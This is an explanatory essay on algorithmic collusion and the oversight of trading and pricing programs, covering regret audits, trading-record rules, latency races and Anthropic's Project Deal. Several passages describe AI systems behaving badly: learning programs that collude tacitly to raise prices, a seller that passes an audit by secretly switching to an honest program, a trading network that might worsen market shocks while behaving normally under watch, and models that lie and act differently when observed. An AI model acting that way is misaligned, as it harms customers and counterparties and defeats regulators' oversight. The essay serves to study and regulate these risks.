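Training takes a very long time. The pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds or more, and a shop that changes its prices once a day would take over a thousand years to complete half a million. The trading programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second, that is between about 230 days and nearly 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train their programs in simulated markets first. That solves the time problem, but two real funds would each train against a guess at the other, whereas the rivals in the experiments learned together throughout. Language models don't need this long training, which makes the GPT-4 results more worrying in this respect.

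The markets in these studies are also very simple. The speculators know the asset's true value exactly, and there are usually two of them. Goldstein argues that experiments on programs carry over to reality better than experiments on people, because being in a laboratory does not change how a program behaves. This is a fair point about the program, but a real market would still differ from the simulated one, because new competitors arrive and firms replace their software.

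Results can also depend on how the program learns. Dou and colleagues found collusion across a broad range of learning speeds and exploration rates. But in a simpler pricing game, the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes got prices much closer to the competitive level by having each program also update its estimates for actions it had not taken, using what those actions would have earned. This works only if the program has enough information about the market to calculate those earnings.

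The main evidence from outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. In local markets with only two stations, margins rose when both appeared to have adopted the software, by 28 percent in an early version of the study, but not when only one had. The increase began about a year after adoption, which would fit programs gradually learning not to compete.

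This is suggestive, and the comparison with single adopters helps rule out the idea that the software simply makes any station better at pricing. But the researchers had to infer who had adopted it and could not inspect the programs, so they couldn't force a station to cut its price and watch how its neighbor responded. Even if the software caused the higher margins, they could not tell from the data whether the stations were retaliating, making the same mistake, or using a rule that someone had written.

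There is no comparable study in finance, and Goldstein notes that no available data show which traders use which algorithms. Dou and colleagues point to early signs of adoption, including US regulators' approval of a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, though that program adjusts how an order executes rather than deciding what to buy. In late November 2026, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of agents going rogue and the value of personal relationships. Traders have an interest in saying so, but there is little evidence against it. Autonomous speculators that learn from each other in live markets still seem uncommon, though a fund with a profitable one would have no reason to announce it.

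### Looking for an agreement

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion," asking, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behavior, and count traders as colluding if they earn more than competition would allow and each could gain in the short run by changing strategy at the others' expense.

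Competition law mostly supports Brown's view. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires some form of agreement. Two shops do not break it if each separately decides against cutting prices because a cut would start a price war. Investigators therefore look for messages, meetings or other signs of a shared plan. This has been workable because people find it hard to sustain collusion without talking. If programs can do so without communicating, the same harm can occur without leaving such evidence. Dou and colleagues point out that collusion is even harder to police in finance, because traders have many lawful reasons to communicate and it is difficult to distinguish lawful communication from manipulation.

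Responsibility is also unclear. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, cites a warning from the French and German competition authorities that opaque algorithms make it hard to tell whether conduct is anticompetitive and which firm is responsible. The but-for test does not single out either of two speculators who retaliate, as with the two booksellers. The OECD suggests examining a firm's design choices and oversight, and asking whether it could have foreseen and prevented what its program did, instead of relying only on proof of intent.

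A firm could do some of this checking itself. To look for retaliation, it could feed its trading program a record of a large price move and see whether the program then trades more aggressively, though that could also have an innocent purpose. The firm doesn't need its rival's program for this test, but a program with the learning bias would pass it because it doesn't react to its rival at all. To find that bias, the firm would have to estimate what larger orders would have earned, which is similar to the idea behind tests that judge a pricing program by its regret.

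## Auditing a pricing algorithm by its regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a way for a regulator to audit two pricing programs that it suspects have stopped competing. The seller's program logs its prices and sales while it runs, and the regulator works out from the log how much profit the seller passed up. The regulator could instead ask to read the code, but that takes expensive experts and may expose trade secrets, and a neural network's code reveals little about the prices it will set. The regulator could also run the programs on invented market data, but a program can behave well in a test and badly in use, as Volkswagen's diesel engines did.

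### Three kinds of regret

Regret compares what a seller earned with what it would have earned at other prices, if its rivals had charged exactly what they did charge. The simplest version, external regret, uses the best single price as the comparison. Over T rounds it is:

regret = (highest total profit from any single price − actual total profit) / T

Suppose a seller charges 10 for 100 rounds. It sells 125 units in total, each of which costs it 6, so it earns 500. If it had charged 8 and its rivals' prices had stayed the same, it would have sold 310 units and earned 620. If no other price would have earned more, its average regret is (620 − 500)/100, or 1.2 a round. Researchers call a learning program "no-regret" if this average shrinks towards zero over time, whatever its rivals do.

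External regret can miss collusion when a seller has inside knowledge of its customers. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each customer values each seller's product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Competition would lead to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. Instead, the second seller charges everyone 0.66. The first can recognise customers who value neither product above 0.5, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Its average profit per customer works out as follows:

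| First seller's prices | Profit |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to the customers it recognises, 0.66 to the rest | 0.178 |
| The best single price for everyone, about 0.52 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 to the customers it recognises, 0.60 to the rest | 0.191 |

No single price would have earned more than the prices the seller charged, so the seller has no external regret. Swap regret, also called calibrated regret, measures how much more the seller could have earned by replacing each price it used with a different one in just the rounds where it used that price. The seller's swap regret is at least 0.013, because 0.60 would have earned more in the rounds where it charged 0.66.

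The proposal uses swap regret because of a result from game theory. If every seller's swap regret shrinks to zero, their prices over time match an equilibrium of a one-round market, where nobody can threaten a later price war. The same isn't true of external regret. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that sellers with no external regret can in theory keep prices as high as they like, although two common no-regret programs reached competitive prices in simulation.

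*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) introduces the third kind, pessimistic regret, to deal with gaps in the log.

### Estimating the 620

A seller who charges 10 in every round leaves no evidence of how much it would have sold at 8. The audit therefore works only if the program sometimes varies its price at random.

Suppose the program charges 8 with 10 percent probability in each round and otherwise charges 10. Over 100 rounds, it charges 8 ten times and earns 62 in those rounds. The auditor divides 62 by 0.1 to estimate that charging 8 throughout would have earned 620. The other 90 rounds bring in 450, so the seller's total earnings are 512 and its estimated regret is 1.08 per round.

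If the seller had tried the lower price only on quiet Mondays, the auditor could learn little from those ten rounds about the other 90. Random rounds are a fair sample of both the customers and the rivals' prices, so the auditor needs no records from the rivals, but the log must include the probabilities the program used to draw each price. The buyers' tests of ad exchanges also relied on random variation, but they tested the venue rather than a competitor.

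The 2024 version required the program to give every possible price some chance of being chosen in every round. Firms may have harmless reasons not to, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00 or avoiding the number 13. The 2025 version lets them leave prices out, but the auditor then assumes whatever is least favorable to the seller about each missing price. Since customers don't buy more when the price goes up, the seller in the example could have sold at most 310 units at 9. The auditor assumes that it would have sold all 310, for a profit of 930, which puts its pessimistic regret at 4.18 or more. If it would have sold far fewer, the seller has to prove it, which it can do by charging 9 in some random rounds.

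### How much data the test needs

Ten rounds are far too few. If the seller had happened to sell five more units in them, the estimate would have risen from 620 to 720. Hartline and colleagues prove that the test is reliable after this many rounds:

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/q + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest of them, and q is the smallest probability the program gives to any price it uses. The audit passes a seller whose regret is r or less and fails one whose regret is 2r or more, with an error rate of at most α in each case.

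With ten prices up to 1, each used at least 1 percent of the time, a permitted regret of 0.01 and an error rate of 5 percent, the formula gives about 170 billion rounds. A market with a million rounds a day would take more than 460 years. Using every price at least 5 percent of the time would cut that to 20 years, but half of all prices would be random. Random prices lose the seller money, which counts as regret in the audit.

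The formula covers the worst case, and a useful estimate can take much less data. In a simulation by Hartline and colleagues, a million rounds were enough to show a clear difference in regret between a seller's true cost and a wrongly assumed one. They still regard the data requirement as a limitation and think the method best suits online markets with very frequent sales. A shop that changes its prices once a day would produce too little data to use it.

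### Low regret as a legal standard

American courts look for an agreement partly because they cannot know what sellers are thinking. Hartline and colleagues suggest a standard that doesn't require this knowledge either, under which a seller is not colluding if it responds about as well as possible to the market it faces, whatever its rivals do. Sellers may still charge similar prices for good reasons, as when every hotel in a business district charges more on weekdays. Programs that meet the standard already exist, so a regulator could require every pricing algorithm to meet it without driving algorithms out of the market.

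The standard applies whatever the reason for a high price. When both of Calvano's programs charged the monopoly price, each could have earned 0.075 more a round by undercutting the other, so its regret was at least that much. The regret is the same whether a program had learned that undercutting would start a price war or had never properly learned what undercutting would earn. The auditor can fail the program without knowing the reason, but the engineer who repairs it will need to find out.

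A pass certifies only that the seller responded well to its market during the logged period, not that prices were low or that the program would behave the same way next year. Hartline, Wang and Zhang imagine a seller that secretly flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and an honest one. If the coin picks the honest one, the seller passes. They accept this result because no test based only on the log could detect the coin.

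Failing the audit is also limited evidence of collusion, because a badly written program has regret too. Hartline and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, since good programs are easy to get and a firm has no sound business reason to use a bad one. But the rule would still punish incompetence as well as collusion.

### High prices without threats

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply, and every customer buys from the cheaper one. A monopolist would charge 1, while competition should push the price almost to zero. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that the price can stay high even when one seller has no regret and the other makes no threats.

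The first seller uses a no-regret learning program. The second draws its price at random from the same distribution every round, so it never reacts to its rival and cannot punish it. If that distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the first seller wins the customer at price p with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. Its program learns to charge 0.50, which earns 0.25 a round on average. The second seller wins whenever it draws less than 0.50, and earns 0.125 a round on average. Customers pay 0.375 on average, though competition would have brought the price close to zero.

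A different lottery raises the price much further. The second seller draws its price at random so that it exceeds p with probability 0.37/p, for any p from 0.37 up to just below 1. Every price in that range then earns the first seller the same average amount, p × 0.37/p = 0.37, and a slight change to the lottery makes the top of the range the first seller's best choice. The second seller undercuts that price in about 63 percent of rounds and also earns about 0.37. Customers pay about 0.74, close to what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically for the most profitable lottery. They proved only that prices reach a much smaller fraction of the monopoly price, but the proof covers every no-regret program and any second seller that earns at least as much as it would with purely random prices.

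If the first seller's program also has no swap regret and the second seller uses its best lottery, neither seller can gain noticeably by switching to any other program. This contradicts the view, common among economists, that high prices require either threats or a seller who fails to maximise its profit. It also means a firm entering a market against a certified program has a good reason to choose a strategy that keeps prices high.

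Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller would fail the audit. Its rival charges nearly 1, so the second seller could have earned nearly 1 a round by always charging slightly less. It earned 0.37, which makes its regret about 0.6 a round. The two sellers cannot both have vanishing swap regret while their prices stay above the competitive level. The objection therefore applies to certifying one program and assuming that the market is then competitive, but not to requiring every seller to pass the audit.

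This reply works only if the rival's prices stay fixed, and they would not have. If the second seller had always charged slightly less than 1, the learning program would have started to undercut it and the price would have fallen, so the second seller could not have collected most of that 0.6. The same is true of two programs that retaliate, since a price cut would have started a price war.

Another measure, policy regret, allows for rivals' reactions. Hartline and colleagues reject it for this purpose because programs that minimise it can settle on high prices backed by the threat of punishment. They therefore deliberately hold rivals' behaviour fixed, which makes the test strict. In a 1988 case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when it sets prices. A mandatory regret audit comes close to such an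 order, but it would at least give firms a definite way to comply, which Breyer thought almost impossible to devise.

Hartline also replies, in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), that "collusion is a two-way thing," so a market in which one seller competes properly isn't collusive. He would ban all pricing algorithms except those without swap regret. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the objection, says he has no solution of his own. But he points out that a fixed lottery could be a natural choice for a small seller on Amazon, and that one way to have regret is "just to be kind of dumb," which has not been illegal.

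Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, concedes that nobody can distinguish a seller who deliberately leads prices upwards from one who charges too much out of ignorance. The ban would cover both, but not a person who sets high prices by hand. Hartline accepts that an approved program facing such a person may still charge high prices.

### Costs the regulator does not know

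The seller in the first example had a unit cost of 6. If the cost had been 6.65 or more, charging 10 would have earned more than charging 8, and the regret of 1.2 would disappear. A regulator who knows only that the cost is between 5 and 7 would have to let the seller pass, because the audit uses whichever cost in the range gives the lowest regret.

Hartline and colleagues found that this can happen without anyone lying about costs. They simulated two Q-learning programs with true unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 when calculated with its true cost, so it failed a test with a threshold of 0.006. With an assumed cost of 0.3, its estimated regret was about 0.003, so it passed.

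They suggest that the regulator investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, and that outside suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter. Either would help, but the regulator would need to know something about the seller's business, which a test based on the log was partly meant to avoid.

### Use by regulators, and in bidding and trading

No competition authority appears to have adopted a regret test by late 2026. Recent enforcement has mostly targeted firms that share information through software. In March 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened a case about alleged information sharing among hotels, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *Practical Tips for Businesses*. The US Justice Department's settlements and new laws in California and New York focus on software platforms that pool competitors' data, according to the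 consultancy Secretariat's *Algorithmic Pricing, Antitrust Risk, and the Role of Economic Analysis*. These measures would not stop programs that share no data and learn separately to keep prices high.

Researchers have not agreed on the best audit either. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) propose freezing the firms' programs, recording what they would charge in every situation, and mapping how each set of prices leads to the next. Certain features of the map are associated with schemes of reward and punishment. This method comes closer to explaining the high prices, but the auditor needs access to the programs, which firms may resist more than handing over a log.

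The method also works well for bidding, where part of it originated. Economists already used regret to infer how much bidders in online ad auctions thought an ad was worth. An ad platform has every bid and knows its own rules, so it can calculate, without random experiments, what a different bid would have won and cost. But the measure has to fit the bidder's goal. An autobidder with a return target gives up profit by design to win more ads, so the auditor would have to measure how much more value it could have won while still meeting its target. Checking bidders one at a time can also miss coordination between them, as *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows for programs whose bids rise and fall together.

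Trading is harder to audit this way than pricing. In the simulated market of the previous section, a speculator who held back had a regret of at least 7.8 a round, because a larger order would have earned that much more. That market started afresh with a new asset in every round. On a real exchange, a larger order can move prices for hours and leave the trader holding shares it must sell later, so the auditor cannot treat each order as a separate round. Random orders would give the auditor some evidence, but the trader would risk its own money on each one.

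## Who must keep the record of algorithmic trading and who answers for it

A regret audit requires a log, which most shops have no duty to keep, but firms that trade by computer on a stock exchange do. Trading law is the most developed attempt to oversee machines that compete with each other. It covers how a firm tests a program, how a regulator traces an order back to it, and how someone switches it off. It gives less guidance on who is responsible for a program whose behavior nobody understands, a question central bankers have recently taken up.

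### Rules for a trading program in Europe

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018. It covers programs that make decisions such as whether, when or at what price to place an order, with little or no human involvement. Before using a new or substantially changed program, a firm must test it outside the live market and check that it does nothing unintended, follows each trading venue's rules and does not add to disorder when the market is under stress.

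Once the program is trading, automatic limits apply to the price, size and number of its orders, and the staff watching it must get an alert within five seconds of a problem. Every year the firm assesses its systems and writes a report, which senior managers must approve. It also stress-tests them with twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months. Exchanges must assess themselves every year too.

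The order records are unusually detailed. Each order at a venue carries one code for the person or algorithm that decided to trade and another for the person or algorithm that chose how to carry out the trade. High-frequency firms must keep time-stamped records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, for five years. A European regulator can see from the order itself whether an algorithm made either decision, whereas Eisen had to infer from the prices that programs were setting them.

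Programs that learn make the codes less useful. A firm assigns a code to a program or a trading strategy, so a neural network that retrains overnight might keep its code while its behavior changes. The firm must log important changes to its software, but it may not consider a routine retraining important. Unless the firm also stores each version of the network and its inputs, the record shows which program sent an order, but no one can rerun the decision.

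Firms also need a kill function, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their waiting orders at any or all venues. They can use it before they have diagnosed the problem. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers, and an old function on that server began sending orders. Knight's staff misread the problem and removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made things worse. With a kill function, they could have stopped the orders and looked for the cause afterwards.

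A kill function cannot undo completed trades or sell what the firm has already bought. It can also hurt other traders if many firms use it at once. In the 2010 crash, some stocks ran out of buyers when firms' own safety checks stopped their programs.

### The American database

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a central database of American trading in stocks and options. Securities Lawyer 101, a legal website, traces it to Rule 613, which the SEC adopted after the 2010 crash. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty*, written by an opponent of the system, says it tracks "every quote, order, route, or trade." Investigators can use it to follow an order from the customer's broker, through each firm that handled it, to the exchange where it traded or expired. The database does not cover futures, so it would not have included the E-mini trades at the center of the 2010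 crash.

For years the industry has fought over who should pay for the CAT. Its 2025 budget was initially more than $248 million and was later cut to about $196 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 plan for sharing the cost but left the database running, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The main flaw was that the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The SEC has since approved a two-year plan that splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

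The American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities went back to the same court to dispute that plan too. By late May 2026, the judges had to consider whether to pause fee collection until they had ruled on the funding order, according to SIFMA's *ASA and Citadel Securities v. SEC* (2026). In February, the SEC had told Citadel Securities that it would not act immediately to stop the operators from spending money collected under the old plan, according to Corso's *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending* (2026).

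The dispute matters for investigators because recording less is an easy way to save money. In September 2025 the SEC let the operators scale back some requirements, which it expected to save another $20 million to $27 million that year. The exchanges had proposed leaving out the quotes of options market makers. Those quotes can be the only evidence of a contest that someone lost, but they look like an obvious thing to cut because market makers post and withdraw huge numbers of them that never lead to a trade. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants a review that includes how much data the system collects.

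### A race that leaves one trace

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used evidence of that kind to study latency arbitrage, in which traders race to act on a price that everyone can see is outdated. For example, if index futures in Chicago suddenly rise, existing offers to sell related shares become too cheap. Fast traders rush to buy at the old price (known as sniping), while the sellers rush to cancel their offers. An exchange processes the messages about each share one at a time, so someone wins even if everyone reacts equally fast.

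In an invented race, trader C has offered 800 shares at 1,000 pence each when news makes them worth slightly more:

| Microseconds | Message | Result | Visible in ordinary market data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A tries to buy at 1,000p | Buys 800 shares | Yes |
| 7 | B tries to buy at 1,000p | Fails, nothing left | No |
| 12 | C tries to cancel the offer | Fails, too late | No |

Ordinary market data can include every order waiting at the exchange, every cancellation and every trade, often with very precise times. But B's and C's messages failed, so they do not appear in such data. A researcher would see a normal purchase of 800 shares, with no sign that anyone had raced for them. The exchange, however, received both failed messages and replied to them.

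Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used its legal powers to obtain these messages from the London Stock Exchange. The data included about 2.2 billion messages, covering the 350 largest listed British companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. A single clock had timestamped each message as it reached the outer edge of the exchange's network, after it had left the trader's control. Aquilina and O'Neill worked at the FCA, and Budish is an economist at the University of Chicago.

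They looked for cases where at least two traders acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side, at almost the same time. At least one attempt had to succeed and at least one had to fail, and they could not all be cancellations. To value a win, they compared the price in the race with the market price shortly afterwards. If the market price in the invented race is soon 1,000.25p, A has gained 0.25p on each of 800 shares, or £2.

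Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume. Six firms won 82 percent of the races and had 87 percent of the losses. The average win was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money one second later.

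In about 4 percent of cases, the winner's message had arrived slightly after the first loser's. This happens because the exchange checks incoming messages on several machines in parallel, and some take slightly longer than others. The exchange's record shows that the losing trader's message arrived first, but the trader could not have known why they lost, because traders do not see the time stamps from the edge of the network.

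### Who caused the loss, and what it cost

The but-for test works much better with the complete messages than it did for the 2010 crash. Removing A from the invented race would not have helped C, because B's order arrives 5 microseconds before C's cancellation and would have taken the shares instead. If C's message had arrived at 5 microseconds, A alone would have been responsible. An investigator can repeat this calculation for any race in the data, and can reasonably assume that the other messages would have been the same, since nobody can react to a rival's order within a few microseconds.

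The same method can test the exchange's rule. Suppose the exchange instead ran a frequent batch auction, collecting messages for a thousandth of a second and then processing them together. C's cancellation would arrive in time. Even if C had not noticed the news, A and B would have to outbid each other for the shares, and C would get a better price. C therefore loses because the exchange processes messages one by one, even though A, B and the exchange have all followed the rules.

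Aquilina and colleagues express the cost as a tax on trading. Winnings from races totalled 0.53 hundredths of a percent of the volume traded outside races, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Traders who post offers have to recover what they lose in races by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. This gap cost investors slightly more than 3 hundredths of a percent, and ending the races would cut that cost by about 17 percent if the traders passed on the whole saving. Competition would encourage them to do so but not guarantee it.

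The prize is estimated at about £60 million a year in Britain and around $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is much less certain because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of data on one exchange to markets that work differently. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

Repeating the study across several exchanges would be difficult, because all of them would have to keep failed messages and their clocks would have to agree closely. The American audit trail allows an exchange's clock to be off by up to 100 microseconds and a broker's by up to 50 milliseconds. Clocks this accurate can show the order of events in a half-hour crash, but not who won a race across two exchanges by 7 microseconds.

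### The manager answers for the model

None of the racers in London needed a complicated strategy to win. With a neural network, a regulator could have a complete record of its orders and still not know why it sent them. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, addressed this in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*

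Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, discusses tools that describe a neural network's behavior in simpler terms. A network can have several such descriptions, and the same description can fit networks that differ in small but important ways, so a manager who relies on a description may be surprised by what the network does. Hall argues that the manager is still responsible for any harm caused by the difference between the complex model and a simpler available model, because the manager chose the complex one. Hall adds that the model needs internal limits and a kill switch because nobody can make it fully predictable.

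The European rules require a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its programs work. Hall wants managers to understand more than a simplified description. If nobody has that deeper understanding, the manager still answers for the result. A firm can avoid this by using neural networks only to look for trading ideas and then building those ideas into ordinary programs. Hall understood this to be current practice in 2024.

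Hall gives two reasons why watching a model may not be enough. First, a tiny price movement might turn a trading network's "buy" into a "strong sell," just as a change too small for a person to see can make an image-recognition network confidently mistake a panda for a gibbon. The trading network's supervisor could not easily tell such an error from a real insight. Second, a network might learn that it earns most when markets are unstable. It would then have an incentive to worsen a shock, but might behave normally until one came. Hall therefore wants firms to test their models with deliberately difficult scenarios and alongside other trading agents, and to repeat the tests as the models change.

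By June 2026 the Bank of England was openly planning for agents that act without a person approving each step. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic." It was already unrealistic in the London races, because a person takes about a fifth of a second to react, which is 20,000 times as long as a winning margin of 10 microseconds. Breeden said that supervisors also need to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do, and suggested safeguards that could limit or stop trading across a whole market.

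This does not contradict Hall, since a manager can be responsible for a model without approving each of its trades. Breeden also said that a human must be responsible for the model, according to a Hong Kong news report, now財經's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). She compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. In September Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

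The urgency of the problem depends on how much freedom firms give their agents. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The 2024 speech had already described collusion and amplification as future risks, so Hall's position changed less than these two statements suggest.

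Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives results from an October survey of financial firms by the Bank and the FCA. Four in five of those that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46 percent had agents that could act within set limits. Only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy.

### What liability can do without an explanation

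Making the manager pay for damage can prevent harm even if nobody understands the model. Suppose a complex trading model would earn a firm £2 million more a year than a simple one but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing £300 million of damage to others. The expected damage is £3 million a year. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would choose the simple model, even without knowing how the complex one might fail.

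Liability works only if the firm can pay. A firm with £50 million can lose no more than that, so if the chance of disaster is 1 percent a year, the complex model's expected cost to the firm is only £500,000 a year, and it will take the risk. Regulators can deal with this by requiring more capital or insurance. The chance of disaster is harder to estimate. A firm that believes it is one in a thousand will use the complex model even if it has to pay for all the damage, and a new kind of model has no long record of failures to check that belief against. Liability gives the firm a strong reason to test the model, but the firm still has to work out what to test for.

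Liability also does little to help other firms learn from the failure. After the SEC published its findings on Knight, every trading firm could check whether it had old code on its servers. If a neural network had lost the same amount, Knight could have paid its creditors and deleted the network, and its rivals would have learned only that some network had failed. Knight would have had good reason to investigate if it planned to build another, but little reason to publish its findings. Publishing them matters more if rivals use agents based on the same language model, because they could all have the same fault.

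Air accident investigators publish their findings on causes separately from any decision about blame. A similar system for trading agents would require firms to preserve the failed model as well as the orders it placed. Other researchers could then run the model again, though that would not guarantee an explanation.

### When every firm has kept the rules

It is easiest to hold a manager responsible when one firm's program did something wrong. The Bank of England is now also concerned about harm from agents that all work as intended. According to Business Quarter, the Bank's November 2026 assessment found that agents at different firms responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving less time to react. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents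 and the interactions among many.

Existing rules are poorly suited to contests between firms' programs. A European firm tests whether its own program would add to disorder, but it cannot test against its rivals' programs because it does not have them. If ten firms' agents each pass and then all sell at once, every manager can produce a clean validation report. A court could still hold all ten firms responsible and divide the damages, but working out each firm's contribution would be as hard as it was for the 2010 crash. An equal split would be simpler, but a firm that made its agent more cautious would then pay the full cost of doing so and save only a tenth of any reduction in the damages.

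Putting the duty on whoever sets the contest's rules may make more sense. In the London races, fining A would only have let B win, while a change to the exchange's processing could have protected C. But exchanges sell the fast connections and data that racers need, so they have little reason to end the races. Regulators could order a change, but by the time of the study they had not broadly agreed on what to do about high-speed trading, despite years of investigations in several countries.

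Supervisors could also look for dangerous combinations before they cause harm. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a simulated market for this purpose with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes how language models will act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers will study how the models interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. Breeden said the work could also explore whether agents can take public policy goals into account and whether markets need new safeguards.

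The project examines how agents choose investments, so it is better suited to studying herding over days or weeks than a crash that lasts minutes. Its results will also depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble those that firms use. If it finds that two designs are harmless separately but dangerous together, a supervisor could act without waiting for a crash or deciding whom to blame. The supervisor would still have to choose which firm must change an agent that has passed all its own tests.

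## AI agents bargaining for people in Anthropic's Project Deal

The language models in the BIS project trade in a simulation. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had AI agents bargain over real belongings for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The company also secretly ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker agent than others, to measure how much the model affected the result.

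### Four copies of one market

Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes, asking what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into standing instructions for that person's agent and gave everyone $100 to spend. The market ran on Slack, an office chat program. Software picked agents at random to take a turn, when they could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents never checked with their owners before committing them to a deal.

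Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants could watch one run of each kind, but did not know how the two differed or which one would count. After they answered a survey about all four runs, Anthropic revealed that the real run was one of the two that used only Opus, and people swapped their goods.

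Ordinarily, people who pay for a better agent probably also own better things to sell, so a comparison of their results would mix the two advantages. Assigning models at random removes that link. Anthropic made the comparison more precise by comparing each person's results under the two models, and by comparing prices for the same item.

### What the stronger model was worth

| Comparison | Advantage of Opus | p-value | Approximate 95% range |
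|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 | 0.9 to 3.3 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 | −0.2 to 13.5 |
| Price of an item that each model sold once | $3.64 higher | 0.011 | $0.90 to $6.40 |
| Price when selling, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 | $0.30 to $5.10 |
| Price when buying, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 | $0.50 to $4.40 |

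The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. The ranges are calculated from the estimates and their p-values. They are wide, but the price gaps matter in a market where the median item cost $12. Each deal involved two people, so 186 deals average about 5.4 per person. At roughly $2.50 a deal, the weaker agent would cost its owner about $14, not counting any deals it missed.

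The random draw decided who had which model, but not who traded with whom. Opus agents may have been better at finding keen buyers, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could make the price estimates too high. If so, the higher prices would still be due to the model, but to its searching as well as its haggling.

These estimates imply that if everyone moved from Haiku to Opus, the average price would rise by only 23 cents, because sellers' and buyers' agents would both improve and the two price effects would nearly cancel. So an owner who upgrades alone gains at other people's expense, and loses most of that price advantage once the others upgrade too. The extra deals Opus agents made may be a gain for everyone, or they may be deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. Comparing people within a mixed market cannot show which.

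### One bicycle at two prices

In more than one run, the same person sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer. When Opus represented the seller, it asked for $75. The buyer's agent pointed to the tires and the latch and offered $55, and they agreed on $65. When Haiku represented the seller, the bike sold for $38.

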